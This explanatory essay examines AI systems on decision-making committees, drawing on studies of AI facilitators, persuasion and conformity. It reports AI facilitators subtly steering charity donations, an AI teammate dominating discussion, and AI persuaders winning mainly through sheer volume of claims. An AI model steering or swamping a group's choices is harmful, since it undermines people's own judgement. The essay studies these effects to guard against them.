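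*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* objects that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of people's rights or of obligations towards them, and doubts that algorithmic decision-makers are bound by these rights and obligations in the way human ones are. Even so, the hospital itself has obligations to patients. If it could not explain to them why it rejected the clinic, they would have little chance to find and challenge a mistake.

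### Leaving the facts to the AI and the values to people

A common compromise is to let the AI settle the facts while people settle the values. Suppose the hospital asks its AI system to rank projects by benefit, and that all of the following estimates are correct:

- The scanner starts work immediately, treats 3,000 patients a year and wears out after ten years. Each patient gains 0.02 years of healthy life on average.
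- The larger clinic takes two years to build and then treats 2,500 patients a year for decades. Each patient gains 0.04 years of healthy life on average. There is one chance in five that construction problems prevent it from ever opening.

These facts support different rankings:

| How the AI measures benefit | Scanner | Clinic | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of patients over ten years | 30,000 | 16,000 | Scanner |
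| Average healthy years gained over ten years | 600 | 640 | Clinic |
| Average number of patients over twenty years | 30,000 | 36,000 | Clinic |
| Healthy years gained over ten years, in the worst case | 600 | 0 | Scanner |

The committee could not choose which row to use just by getting more accurate estimates. Counting patients gives a minor improvement the same weight as a life saved. Counting healthy years corrects this but favours people with more healthy life to gain, which can disadvantage older people. A ten-year limit leaves out most of the clinic's future patients. The clinic gains 40 more healthy years on average, and the committee has to decide whether that is worth a one-in-five chance of gaining nothing.

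A single ranking from the AI would hide these choices. The committee can choose the measure, period and attitude to risk itself, or ask for separate rankings for different options. But the estimates also involve smaller choices, such as whether a second visit counts as another patient treated, and no committee could settle all of them. The compromise works best when the group can inspect the choices most likely to change the ranking.

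It also assumes that people are better judges of values than the AI is, which may not always be true. Estlund argues that even a small group with exceptional moral wisdom and practical knowledge would not obviously have a right to rule as a result. If he is correct, an AI with excellent moral judgement would still need some other basis for a right to decide.

### How an AI member should take part

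Lackey's model is about human experts, but it also fits an AI system that advises a group without having a vote. This arrangement leaves the decision with people, who can answer for it. Their decisions are less accurate, however, whenever they reject better advice.

Giving an AI a limited share of the vote would make its analysis count even when people were reluctant to listen. The closest defences of this idea concern human voters. John Stuart Mill proposed extra votes for educated citizens, and Estlund considers a similar argument for economists. The log-odds weights give the share that would make a group most accurate, but they don't explain why members should accept it. Those who decide would no longer have equal votes, and members could lose a close vote because of an AI they cannot hold to account.

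Lange's rule comes closest to supporting an AI that decides subject to a human veto, although he writes about what people should believe. Under this arrangement, people can reject decisions but no longer initiate them, and their veto does little if they cannot understand what they are reviewing. Caplan's example reverses the roles, and a panel of economists blocks a tariff that the majority wants. An AI system could similarly block purchases that failed a safety test and leave the remaining choices to people. Estlund's question would still apply, because blocking a decision is also a use of power.

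Full membership would give the AI the same standing as its colleagues, including a share of responsibility. PhilEvents' workshop page *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* treats it as an open question whether AI systems could be members of group agents, which are organisations, such as companies or courts, that act on their own goals and beliefs.

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List argues that autonomous AI systems can be agents in the same sense as groups. He suggests that group agents are a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics. But moral responsibility requires more than acting on goals. List tentatively argues that AI systems could meet the further conditions, without claiming that they already do.

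List is concerned about responsibility gaps, in which an agent causes harm and the responsibility of the people involved does not fully account for it. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, yet the courts held no one adequately responsible. List thinks treating the company itself as responsible might have closed the gap. An AI system could create a similar gap if it caused harm even though everyone who designed, authorised and operated it had taken proper care.

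List therefore proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if engineers have made it capable of moral agency or someone else has agreed to take on its liability. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, Da Silva replies that requiring moral agency is too demanding, given the technical difficulties and the other ways to check a system's quality. He adds that transferring liability can plausibly fill the gap only if there are independent grounds for holding a group responsible. A hospital seems to meet that condition, since it chose to give the AI a seat and can compensate people harmed by its decisions.

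Mizrahi (2025) argues in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* that language models cannot be epistemic authorities if no one can hold them accountable. This seems too strong, because a forecast can deserve belief even if no one can blame the forecaster. Accountability matters more for the right to decide. People who bear the consequences of a decision can reasonably demand an explanation and a remedy from whoever made it, and at present the hospital and its staff would have to provide both.

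The case for giving an AI system more power is therefore stronger when the people who bear the consequences have agreed to it. Friends who invest their own savings could let an AI system make every investment decision, as long as each of them could withdraw. The hospital's patients have no such choice, so until they or their representatives can approve another arrangement, the hospital can more easily justify using an AI system as an adviser, or as a voting member that the human members can outvote.

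## How AI contributions change what a group discusses

An AI member with no vote can still change a decision, because people decide based on what they have heard and remember. Its facts, questions and summaries take up part of a short discussion and make some considerations more prominent than others. This can help, because human groups are often bad at bringing up important facts.

### Why groups overlook what only one member knows

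Organisations often form committees to combine the knowledge of people who know different things. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus showed that groups often fail to do this in discussion. Researchers have since studied the problem with hidden profiles, tasks in which members can identify the best option only by pooling facts that each holds alone.

Suppose that all four members of the hospital committee know three advantages of the scanner: it would shorten waiting times, it would fit into an existing room, and a grant would cover part of the price. They all know one advantage of the larger clinic, which is that it would end overcrowding. Each member also knows one further advantage of the clinic that nobody else knows. The finance director has a cheap offer from a builder, the head nurse has staff ready to move, a surgeon expects fewer emergency admissions, and the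 patients' representative has heard that a nearby clinic will close. If all these advantages matter equally, the count is:

| Who is counting | Advantages of the scanner | Advantages of the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Any one member | 3 | 2 |
| All four members together | 3 | 5 |

If the committee voted immediately, it would choose the scanner unanimously, and it would be wrong.

Discussion may not help much, because any of the four members can mention a shared fact, but only one can mention a given private fact. Suppose that each member independently mentions each fact they know with probability 0.3. A given shared fact then comes up with probability 1 − 0.7^4, or about 76%, but a given private fact comes up only 30% of the time. At least three of the four private facts must come up before every member can see that the clinic is ahead, and this has about an 8% chance of happening.

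*How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025) describes three habits that make this worse. Groups look for the option most members already prefer instead of exchanging information. They repeat shared facts more often than private ones. Members trust a fact less when nobody else can confirm it, so the finance director's news about the builder may count for little even if she mentions it. People are also more likely to mention facts that support their own first choice. All four members arrive in favour of the scanner, so none has much reason to bring up the clinic's advantages.

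### A facilitator that draws out facts

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* tested whether a facilitator can solve this problem. Of its 1,475 participants, 70 served as human facilitators and the rest formed 281 groups of five. Each group had ten minutes in a text chat to choose the host city for a sporting event.

The researchers used ten facts about each of the three cities. With each favourable fact counted as plus one and each unfavourable fact as minus one, Eldoron scored 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But the researchers divided the facts among the members so that, on each member's own facts, Myloria scored 3 and Eldoron only 1 or 2.

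Some groups had no facilitator, and others saw only a short reminder that people might have different information. The rest had a facilitator, either a human or OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which sent a message every 90 seconds. The facilitators had none of the facts about the cities.

Groups facilitated by GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without a facilitator, and 2.5 more than groups with a human one. Every member contributed at least one fact in 61% of the GPT-4o groups, compared with 39% of groups without a facilitator. One likely reason people shared more is that 68% of GPT-4o's messages addressed a particular member, for example to point out that the group had not yet heard from that person. Only 25% of the human facilitators' messages did so, perhaps because people find it awkward to single someone out.

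However, the groups did not make better choices:

| Facilitation | Groups | Chose Eldoron | Would have chosen Eldoron by adding up the facts they mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 31% | 60% |
| Reminder | 71 | 21% | 48% |
| Human | 70 | 30% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 70 | 23% | 63% |

The differences in the third column are small enough to be due to chance. The last column shows that in at least 40% of the groups with GPT-4o, members mentioned enough facts to identify Eldoron as the best city but still chose another. They gave too much weight to information about the city they had preferred at the start. When groups chose between Myloria and Eldoron, a point on Myloria's score affected the choice 86% more than a point on Eldoron's.

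The extra facts may also have used up time the group needed to think about them. An AI system that kept a running score for each city might have helped more, but a score is close to a recommendation. The researchers chose not to ask GPT-4o for a decision because they wanted the group to make its own.

### An AI member that has facts of its own

Zercher and colleagues gave their AI member both facts and an opinion. They asked 215 students in 81 teams to choose a pilot for an airline from four candidates. The best candidate, Gamma, had seven good attributes and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. Everyone knew 16 of the 40 attributes, but these made Gamma look like a poor choice. Each of the other 24 appeared on only one of three information sheets.

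In 25 teams, three people each had one sheet and worked without an AI. In another 28 teams, three people with one sheet each could also consult Alex, a chatbot given all 40 attributes. In the remaining 28 teams, two people had a sheet each and Alex had the third. Nobody told the teams with Alex how much information it had. All the teams talked face to face for up to half an hour, and those with Alex typed their questions to it on a laptop.

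| Team | Private facts mentioned | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 39% | 7 of 25 (28%) |
| AI with one sheet | 58% | 8 of 28 (29%) |
| AI with all the facts | 79% | 19 of 28 (68%) |

Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The partly informed chatbot therefore enriched the discussion without improving the decision, much like the facilitator in the city experiment. In all eight teams that succeeded with it, at least one member had favoured Gamma before the discussion.

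The partly informed Alex recommended a wrong candidate because the facts on its sheet favored one. Its teams were right to distrust this advice and followed it only 41% of the time, compared with 79% for the fully informed version. But the facts on its sheet were correct, and nobody else had them. The teams asked for these facts repeatedly and discussed them at length, then mostly went back to their original preferences. Zercher and colleagues think the teams distrusted the facts because no person in the room could confirm them. A committee could avoid this mistake by checking an AI's facts separately from its recommendation, since a system can correctly report that a nearby clinic will close and still rank the projects badly.

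The fully informed chatbot's success is harder to interpret because it supplied all the facts and also named the right candidate. A team could succeed just by following it, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the facts contributed on their own. Teams with the partly informed version also had one fewer person, which may have changed how they talked. And Alex ran on GPT-3.5, which is very old by late-2026 standards.

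The main obstacle is that an AI system cannot use information that members have never written down or told it, and a newer model would have the same limit. The hospital's system would have the builder's offer only if the finance director entered it. If every member entered what they knew before the meeting, the system could show the committee all five advantages of the clinic, but someone would still have to notice that a private piece of information was relevant.

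### Group statements written by an AI system

When members disagree about aims as well as facts, more information may not lead them to agree. An AI system can instead draft a position for the group to accept. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024).

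Each participant first wrote an opinion on a social or political question. The system drafted several group statements, predicted how each participant would rank them, and selected the one with the best combined ranking. Participants then criticised that statement, and the system revised it.

In experiments with 5,734 people, participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer and less biased. Many participants changed their views during the process, and views within groups converged. Successful statements accounted for dissenting opinions while respecting the majority's position. A virtual citizens' assembly in the United Kingdom gave similar results.

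These results are about agreement, but a statement that everyone accepts can leave the difficult decision unresolved. All four members of the hospital committee might endorse a statement that the hospital should serve as many patients as possible and protect those with the least access to care, but still have to choose between the scanner and the clinic.

The participants also communicated through the system rather than with each other. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* distinguishes this structured procedure from taking part in a live discussion, where an AI system also has to decide when to speak and to whom. Someone who reads a finished statement cannot ask the person who wrote a minority opinion what they meant, or notice that another member hesitated before agreeing.

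### Steering in the charity experiment

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) studied AI-written summaries in live discussion. In their two studies at Google DeepMind, 879 participants in groups of three helped divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities.

Each group went through three rounds, with three of the charities in each. In each round, members divided a budget individually, discussed it in a text chat for five minutes, and then divided it again individually. Groups whose members agreed more had more influence on the final donations, and the researchers told participants this in advance.

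The first study compared three models from different companies in 68 groups. All three had the same brief instructions to help the group reach consensus. In the second study, each of 225 groups worked with no facilitator and with each of two AI facilitators, in random order. Both facilitators ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, but one concentrated on summarising. The other, which the researchers called principles-based, watched for problems such as quick agreement without reasons and responded with questions or prompts.

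The researchers measured consensus with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the actual disagreement in a group with the disagreement expected by chance, and rescaled it to run from 0 to 100. Neither facilitator increased consensus significantly, but the median score after discussion was already 100, which left little room for improvement. The result therefore doesn't show that AI facilitation would fail in a group with serious disagreements. It also doesn't refute the findings on the Habermas Machine, because people disagree more about divisive political questions than these participants did about charities.

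But the facilitators did affect where the money went. The Global Fund for Women, a women's rights charity, received 5.5 percentage points less of the budget with the principles-based facilitator than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one.

A consensus score cannot detect a shift that moves every member equally. If all three members of a group would give a charity 40% of the budget, but a facilitator's summary leads them all to give it 34%, the score is the same because they agree perfectly in both cases.

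The evidence for steering comes from an exploratory analysis, so it is weaker than if the researchers had planned to look for it. Comparing nine charities under two facilitators gives 18 chances of a misleading result, and at the usual 5% threshold, about one of those would look significant by luck. The shifts for the Global Fund for Women had p-values below 0.001, so luck is an unlikely explanation for them. Repeating the experiment with the same charities and a prediction made in advance would still be useful.

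The results show that a facilitator with no stated preference can alter a choice that was supposed to express the group members' preferences. Nothing suggests that anyone intended to take money away from this charity. The results also do not show that the groups made a worse choice, because there is no correct way to divide money between women's rights and clean oceans.

### The illusion of inclusion

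Participants in the charity experiment clearly preferred having a facilitator. When they explained why, 90 who preferred the summarising facilitator and 106 who preferred the principles-based one mentioned inclusion, for example that the facilitator made sure everyone was heard. Nobody who preferred no facilitator gave inclusion as a reason.

The transcripts show no consistent change in how equally people participated. Parisi and colleagues measured inequality as the variance in how many messages each member sent, which was 2.22 without a facilitator, 2.39 with the summarising facilitator and 2.14 with the principles-based one. People also sent slightly fewer messages when a facilitator was present, 14 per discussion compared with 15.

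Parisi and colleagues call this an illusion of inclusion, but their survey results don't fully fit that description. After each round, participants rated how heard and understood they felt on a five-point scale. The average was 4.5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either kind. Participants praised the facilitators for including everyone, but they did not report feeling more heard.

Counting messages also misses part of what inclusion means. If a quiet member makes one suggestion and the facilitator repeats it to the group, the others may consider it more seriously, even though she has sent no more messages than before. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to trace whose ideas ended up in the decision.

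In the city experiment, the facilitator broadened participation, at least in that more groups heard a fact from every member. Its instructions were to make sure everyone spoke, and each member had information the others needed, whereas in the charity experiment everyone had the same information about the charities. An AI facilitator can therefore include people meaningfully, but a committee should not take members' satisfaction as evidence that it has.

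Satisfaction with a facilitator may be an especially bad guide when a decision matters most. Participants who cared more about how the money was divided were less likely to want a discussion without a facilitator. If people on important committees feel the same way, they will welcome a facilitator that could be steering them.

### How much of the discussion an AI takes up

Language models write quickly and at length, and in most of the charity discussions the AI wrote more words than all three people combined:

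| Facilitator in Parisi and colleagues' studies | Words from the AI | Words from the three people | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, brief instructions | 579 | 100 | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, brief instructions | 539 | 116 | 82% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, brief instructions | 226 | 122 | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, summarising | 186 | 128 | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, principles-based | 120 | 132 | 48% |
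| None | 0 | 134 | 0% |

Participants liked Claude 4.5 Haiku least of the three models in the first study, although it wrote the least and left people the most room to talk. The two Gemini facilitators with fuller instructions wrote much less than the one with brief instructions. This comparison spans two studies, but it suggests that an organisation can reduce an AI member's share of the discussion just by changing its instructions.

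An AI system can steer a discussion even when it contributes a smaller share of the words. The principles-based facilitator wrote the fewest words, yet donations shifted most in its discussions. One well-timed question can influence a group more than several paragraphs that people skim.

An AI system can also dominate a group when it takes part as an equal. In *Read the Room or Lead the Room*, Choi, Samadi and colleagues (2025) studied teams that included an autonomous agent built on GPT-4. The agent was often wordy and repetitive as it led the planning and pushed the group towards a decision.

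*The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (2026), a later study by Nia Nixon and colleagues in the same research group, compared 16 teams of two students and an AI with 17 teams of three students. Each team discussed a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue in an 18-minute text chat. The AI, a small Gemini model, talked more than anyone else and added the least new information. The students who worked with it responded less to one another and reported a weaker sense of belonging and lower status. They felt less valued in teams where the AI dominated the chat more.

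In *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* (2026), the consultant Scott Graffius accepts the experiment's findings for this setting but thinks the study's title claims too much. The teams with the AI had only two people who could respond to each other, which could by itself explain part of the difference. The researchers did not vary how much the AI talked, so they cannot show that its dominance made students feel less valued. They also tested only one talkative persona, on a weak model, with students who had just met. Graffius sells advice on teamwork and promotes his own framework in the article, but these objections are sound.

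Even so, the hospital committee should take the result seriously. If members respond to the AI instead of to each other, the surgeon is less likely to ask the patients' representative about the clinic that will close. The AI's repetition then wastes time and also makes private facts less likely to come up.

### How neutral contributions shift a result

Parisi and colleagues read the transcripts of the charity discussions to find out how the facilitators had influenced the division of the money. They noticed that facilitators often repeated the divisions that members had proposed, including unusual ones. Repetition could make an unusual proposal seem more legitimate and turn its figures into anchors, numbers that pull people's later judgements towards them. The participants also had a reason to agree quickly, which made it convenient to settle on numbers already on the screen.

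Suppose three people are deciding what share of a budget the clinic should get. Two propose 30% and the third proposes 60%, so the average is 40%. The facilitator accurately reports that proposals range from 30% to 60%, without recommending a figure. If the group then chooses the midpoint, the clinic gets 45%. The summary left out that 30% had twice as much support as 60%.

This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test what happens when a facilitator stops repeating proposals. The larger shift came from the facilitator that mostly asked questions, so summaries probably do not explain the whole effect.

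How a summary groups facts can matter as much as the numbers it contains. In the hidden-profile example, the clinic has five advantages and the scanner three once members have shared all their private facts. If the AI lists the scanner's three advantages separately but combines the clinic's four private ones under "practical benefits", members see three points for the scanner and two for the clinic, the same misleading count they started with, even though every fact has come up.

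The order of questions can decide an outcome outright. The charity experiment did not test this, but Condorcet's case of options that beat one another in a circle shows how it works. Suppose three committee members rank the scanner, the clinic and a year's delay as follows:

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | Scanner | Clinic | Delay |
| Head nurse | Clinic | Delay | Scanner |
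| Finance director | Delay | Scanner | Clinic |

The scanner beats the clinic by two votes to one, the clinic beats a delay, and a delay beats the scanner. If the facilitator first asks the group to choose between the scanner and the clinic, the scanner wins that vote and then loses to a delay. Starting with the clinic and a delay makes the scanner the final winner, and starting with the scanner and a delay makes it the clinic. Whoever sets the order therefore picks the winner. "Shall we first settle which project we prefer?" sounds like ordinary good management, but it sets the order that ends in a delay.

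Even without such a cycle, the first question uses up time and attention. The hospital estimates that over ten years the scanner would treat more patients and the clinic would add more healthy years of life. In a short meeting, members may discuss only the measure that the AI asks about first.

An AI system can also influence what people talk about after it stops speaking. *Collective Attention in Human-AI Teams* (2024) describes an experiment in which 69 people in 20 teams worked on a task for 40 minutes with a voice assistant. The assistant sounded either human or robotic and was either helpful or unhelpful. A later version, *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024), reports that the assistant reliably shifted what the teams paid attention to and that team members picked up its language when they talked to each other.

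The teams resisted some of this influence when the assistant was easy to treat as an outsider. Those with an unhelpful, robotic-sounding assistant adopted the least of its language and were the most cohesive. When an unhelpful assistant sounded human, cohesion was low and members rarely said "we". A human-sounding voice may therefore make an unhelpful AI member harder to ignore. Each condition had only about five teams, so a larger experiment is needed to confirm this.

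A member who attends one meeting is unlikely to notice any of these effects. Parisi and colleagues could see the shift in donations only because they compared averages across hundreds of discussions. An organisation that makes many similar decisions, such as a foundation that awards grants every month, could do the same by using an AI facilitator in a randomly chosen half of its meetings and comparing the results. The hospital committee will buy one scanner at most, so it has to rely on simpler precautions. Members can set the order of questions and votes themselves, ask the AI to report how many people support each proposal, and ask anyone who raised a fact to check its wording in the summary.

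## How groups come to agree with the AI

The hospital committee voted three to one for the scanner that its AI system had recommended, but the count does not show why the three agreed. The AI's arguments may have persuaded them. One of them may have had doubts but gone along because everyone else seemed convinced. Or all three may have asked the same AI system the night before and arrived with its answer.

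People treat agreement as a sign that a choice is right, so it matters why each member agreed. A member's vote is some evidence for the choice if they weighed the argument and accepted it, but not if they gave way to an apparent majority. If three members repeat one system's answer, the committee counts three votes that all rest on one opinion.

### Persuasion by argument

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or AI persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political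 topic.

Some of the human persuaders were very good. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems still changed people's minds more:

| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
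|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching tool let debaters reread their old conversations and see what the AI would have written at any point. Among participants who opposed a proposal at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on which group the human came from.

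In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7 pence, while the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The AI made about 37 checkable claims in a typical conversation. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

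Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. The share of a partner's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had made things up.

This is a problem for a committee whose AI member writes most of the words, as it did in most of the charity discussions Parisi and colleagues studied. Members may favour the scanner because they have read twenty points in its favour, without checking any. A word limit would help only partly, because the slowed-down AI was still as persuasive as the coached debaters.

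When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the policy experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. But if a committee votes the same afternoon it consults the AI, the hospital will own the scanner before the members drift back to their earlier views.

### From one listener to a committee

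These experiments most closely resemble a member talking to an AI system alone before a meeting. In the meeting itself, other members can correct the AI's false claims in front of everyone, as the surgeon could if she recognized one. But a member whom the AI has persuaded can also repeat its arguments to colleagues who would have ignored them coming from the AI. Because the experiments study one-to-one conversations, they cannot show which effect is larger.

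Committee members may also be harder to persuade than the participants, who were online volunteers talking to strangers. The AI's lead over humans was smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). Members may also trust a colleague of ten years more than any stranger, human or AI.

The researchers had instructed the AI systems to persuade, whereas a hospital would probably ask its system for a balanced analysis. Participants who changed their opinion about a policy also weren't necessarily making a mistake, since they may have accepted a good argument. These figures therefore measure influence but don't directly measure overreliance.

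### Yielding to a panel of AI advisers

People also change their answers simply because others agree with one another. In experiments by the psychologist Solomon Asch, people answered an easy visual question after everyone else in the room had given the same wrong answer, and they gave that answer too in 37% of trials. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, distinguish two reasons for conforming. People may think the majority is probably right (informational conformity), or they may want to avoid the social consequences of standing apart (normative conformity).

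Their experiment tested whether AI advisers have a similar effect. Each of 348 participants in Japan judged 50 cases on one of three questions: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed-dater would want to see a partner again. They answered, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. Their first answers were right about 64% of the time, and each AI was right exactly 70% of the time.

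Three advisers were better than one on two of the tasks. Final accuracy on the income questions was 73.7% with three and 70.6% with one, and the median on the dating questions was 68% with three and 64% with one. The difference on reoffending was small enough to be due to chance. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

Whether the AIs agreed mattered much more than how many there were. With three advisers, this is how often participants who had started with the right answer kept it when most of the panel was wrong:

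| Question | All three AIs wrong | Two wrong, one right |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

In panels of five, a single dissenting AI had a similar effect. When participants disagreed with the majority about reoffending, they switched to its answer 67% of the time if the panel was unanimous and 38% of the time if one AI dissented. A three-to-two split mostly confused people. They rarely switched, and their answers did not improve.

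Following a unanimous panel can be sensible. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, they are right 93% of the time when they all agree, while the majority is right 70% of the time when they split two to one. Some participants described feeling pushed by the majority. But people who reported more pressure switched significantly more often in only one of nine combinations of task and panel size, so informational conformity, in which people treat others' agreement as evidence, probably explains most of the result.

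Participants in the experiment received advice individually, so the results do not show what happens when colleagues are watching. The advisers were also simple statistical models, with explanations written by GPT-4o. But the danger of manufactured unanimity carries over to committees. A supplier could present three versions of one language model as three advisers, and members would feel pressure to go along with them when they agreed, even if all three made the same errors.

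### A naming game with 24 players

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when AI agents are presented as ordinary participants rather than advisers. Groups of 24 played a 40-round game. In each round, the software paired players at random and showed everyone the same abstract shape. Each player described it in one English sentence, then saw their partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. Higher scores earned more money. Players knew that some partners might be AI agents, but not how many.

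The researchers measured consensus as the average similarity in meaning between all the descriptions in the last round:

| Share of AI agents | People and agents | Consensus compared with the all-human group | Who moved further towards the other side's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 21 and 3 | 8% higher | Agents, though possibly by chance |
| 33.3% | 16 and 8 | 23% lower | People |
| 50% | 12 and 12 | 15% lower | People |
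| 75% | 6 and 18 | 4% higher | People |

A few agents helped people agree on a human description, with words such as "rabbit" and "sit". When a third or half of the players were agents, people and agents favoured different descriptions. At 75%, the group agreed strongly again, but on the agents' kind of description, which used "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical".

The agents influenced wording more than their numbers would suggest. When they made up one-third of the group, they scored 60.7% for their contribution to the final vocabulary, on a scale where 50% means that agents and people contributed equally per head. If every word had that score, the agents produced about 44% of each word's early uses.

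The AI agents had this influence partly because their descriptions were similar from the start, and partly because they changed their descriptions less than people did in the early rounds. Chen and colleagues also ran the one-third condition with a smaller model whose wording was less consistent. Consensus rose from 0.534 to 0.725, slightly above the all-human group's 0.695, because the people could converge among themselves. When the researchers instead told the original agents to stick to their own wording, consensus fell by about another 10%, but the agents gained influence over the ideas in the final descriptions.

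The pattern needs to be replicated before anyone relies on the exact percentages. Judging from the participant numbers, each share was tested with a single group of 24, so one popular description in an early round could have changed a result. The agents also all ran on one family of models, and everyone described the same shape.

Naming a shape is also very different from choosing a policy. No description in the game was correct, and players earned money only by matching each other, so nobody had a reason to insist on "rabbit", while the head nurse has good reasons to insist on the clinic. The game is better evidence about how a committee settles on the words it uses. If the AI's drafts keep referring to "throughput" and members gradually stop talking about people who cannot get an appointment, they may have accepted a way of comparing the projects without discussing it.

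### One source behind several opinions

Members can also agree with the AI before anyone has spoken. In the earlier committee, five people are each right 65% of the time and an AI member is right 90% of the time. Suppose the AI and three people support the scanner and the other two people oppose it. The vote is four to two whether or not the members judged independently. If all six did, there is a 94% chance that the scanner is the right choice. If the three supporters got their answer from the same model as the AI member, the chance is only 72%, because their votes add no evidence to the AI's.

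A formula gives the number of independent opinions that a set of linked opinions is worth:

Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of members and r is the average correlation between two members' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, credits the formula to the statistician Leslie Kish.

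The effective number of members is how many independent members would produce an equally good average. Suppose each of n members estimates how many patients the scanner would treat, and the committee averages the estimates. If the members' errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the variance of the average, which measures how far off it tends to be, is one member's variance divided by n. If the errors tend to point the same way, they cancel less, and this variance is multiplied by 1 + (n − 1) × r, where r is the correlation between members' errors. Dividing n by that factor gives the effective number, which is only a rough guide for yes-or-no votes.

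Seven members with a correlation of 0.6 count as 7/4.6, or about 1.5. More members would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r:

| Average correlation | 3 members | 7 members | 15 members | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 7 | 15 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The correlation between members' errors would reach 0.6 if each member followed the same model on about 77% of questions. This assumes that each member adopts the model's answer on a random share f of questions and otherwise judges alone, and that the model is as accurate as the members. Two members' errors are then linked only when both follow the model, so the correlation is f². If members follow the model half the time, the correlation is 0.25, and seven members are equivalent to 2.8 independent ones.

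An average correlation does not show which members are linked. If four of seven equally accurate members copy one model and the other three judge independently, a simple average of all seven is worth 2.6 independent opinions. If the committee knows about the copying, it can treat the four as a single bloc, as Shapley and Grofman suggested. The bloc and the other three members then provide four independent opinions.

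### How far different models share errors

Members could each consult a different AI system instead. This helps less than one might expect, because different companies' models often make the same mistakes.

Kohli gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single model's 71.8%. Models with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

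Cleverer ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy. The human annotators' errors were also correlated, but less strongly. The effective number of human annotators was between 4.0 and 5.8 across three sets of questions.

*SynthAVE* (2026) applies the same formula to 21 configurations of AI judges in an e-commerce project and finds that they are equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so changing supplier does make the judges somewhat more independent. Unlike most of Kohli's panels, this one did better than any of its individual judges.

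Choosing the most accurate models may make shared errors more likely. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had made them.

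Those models are old, but *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* found the same tendency in an October 2026 test of 15 models. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

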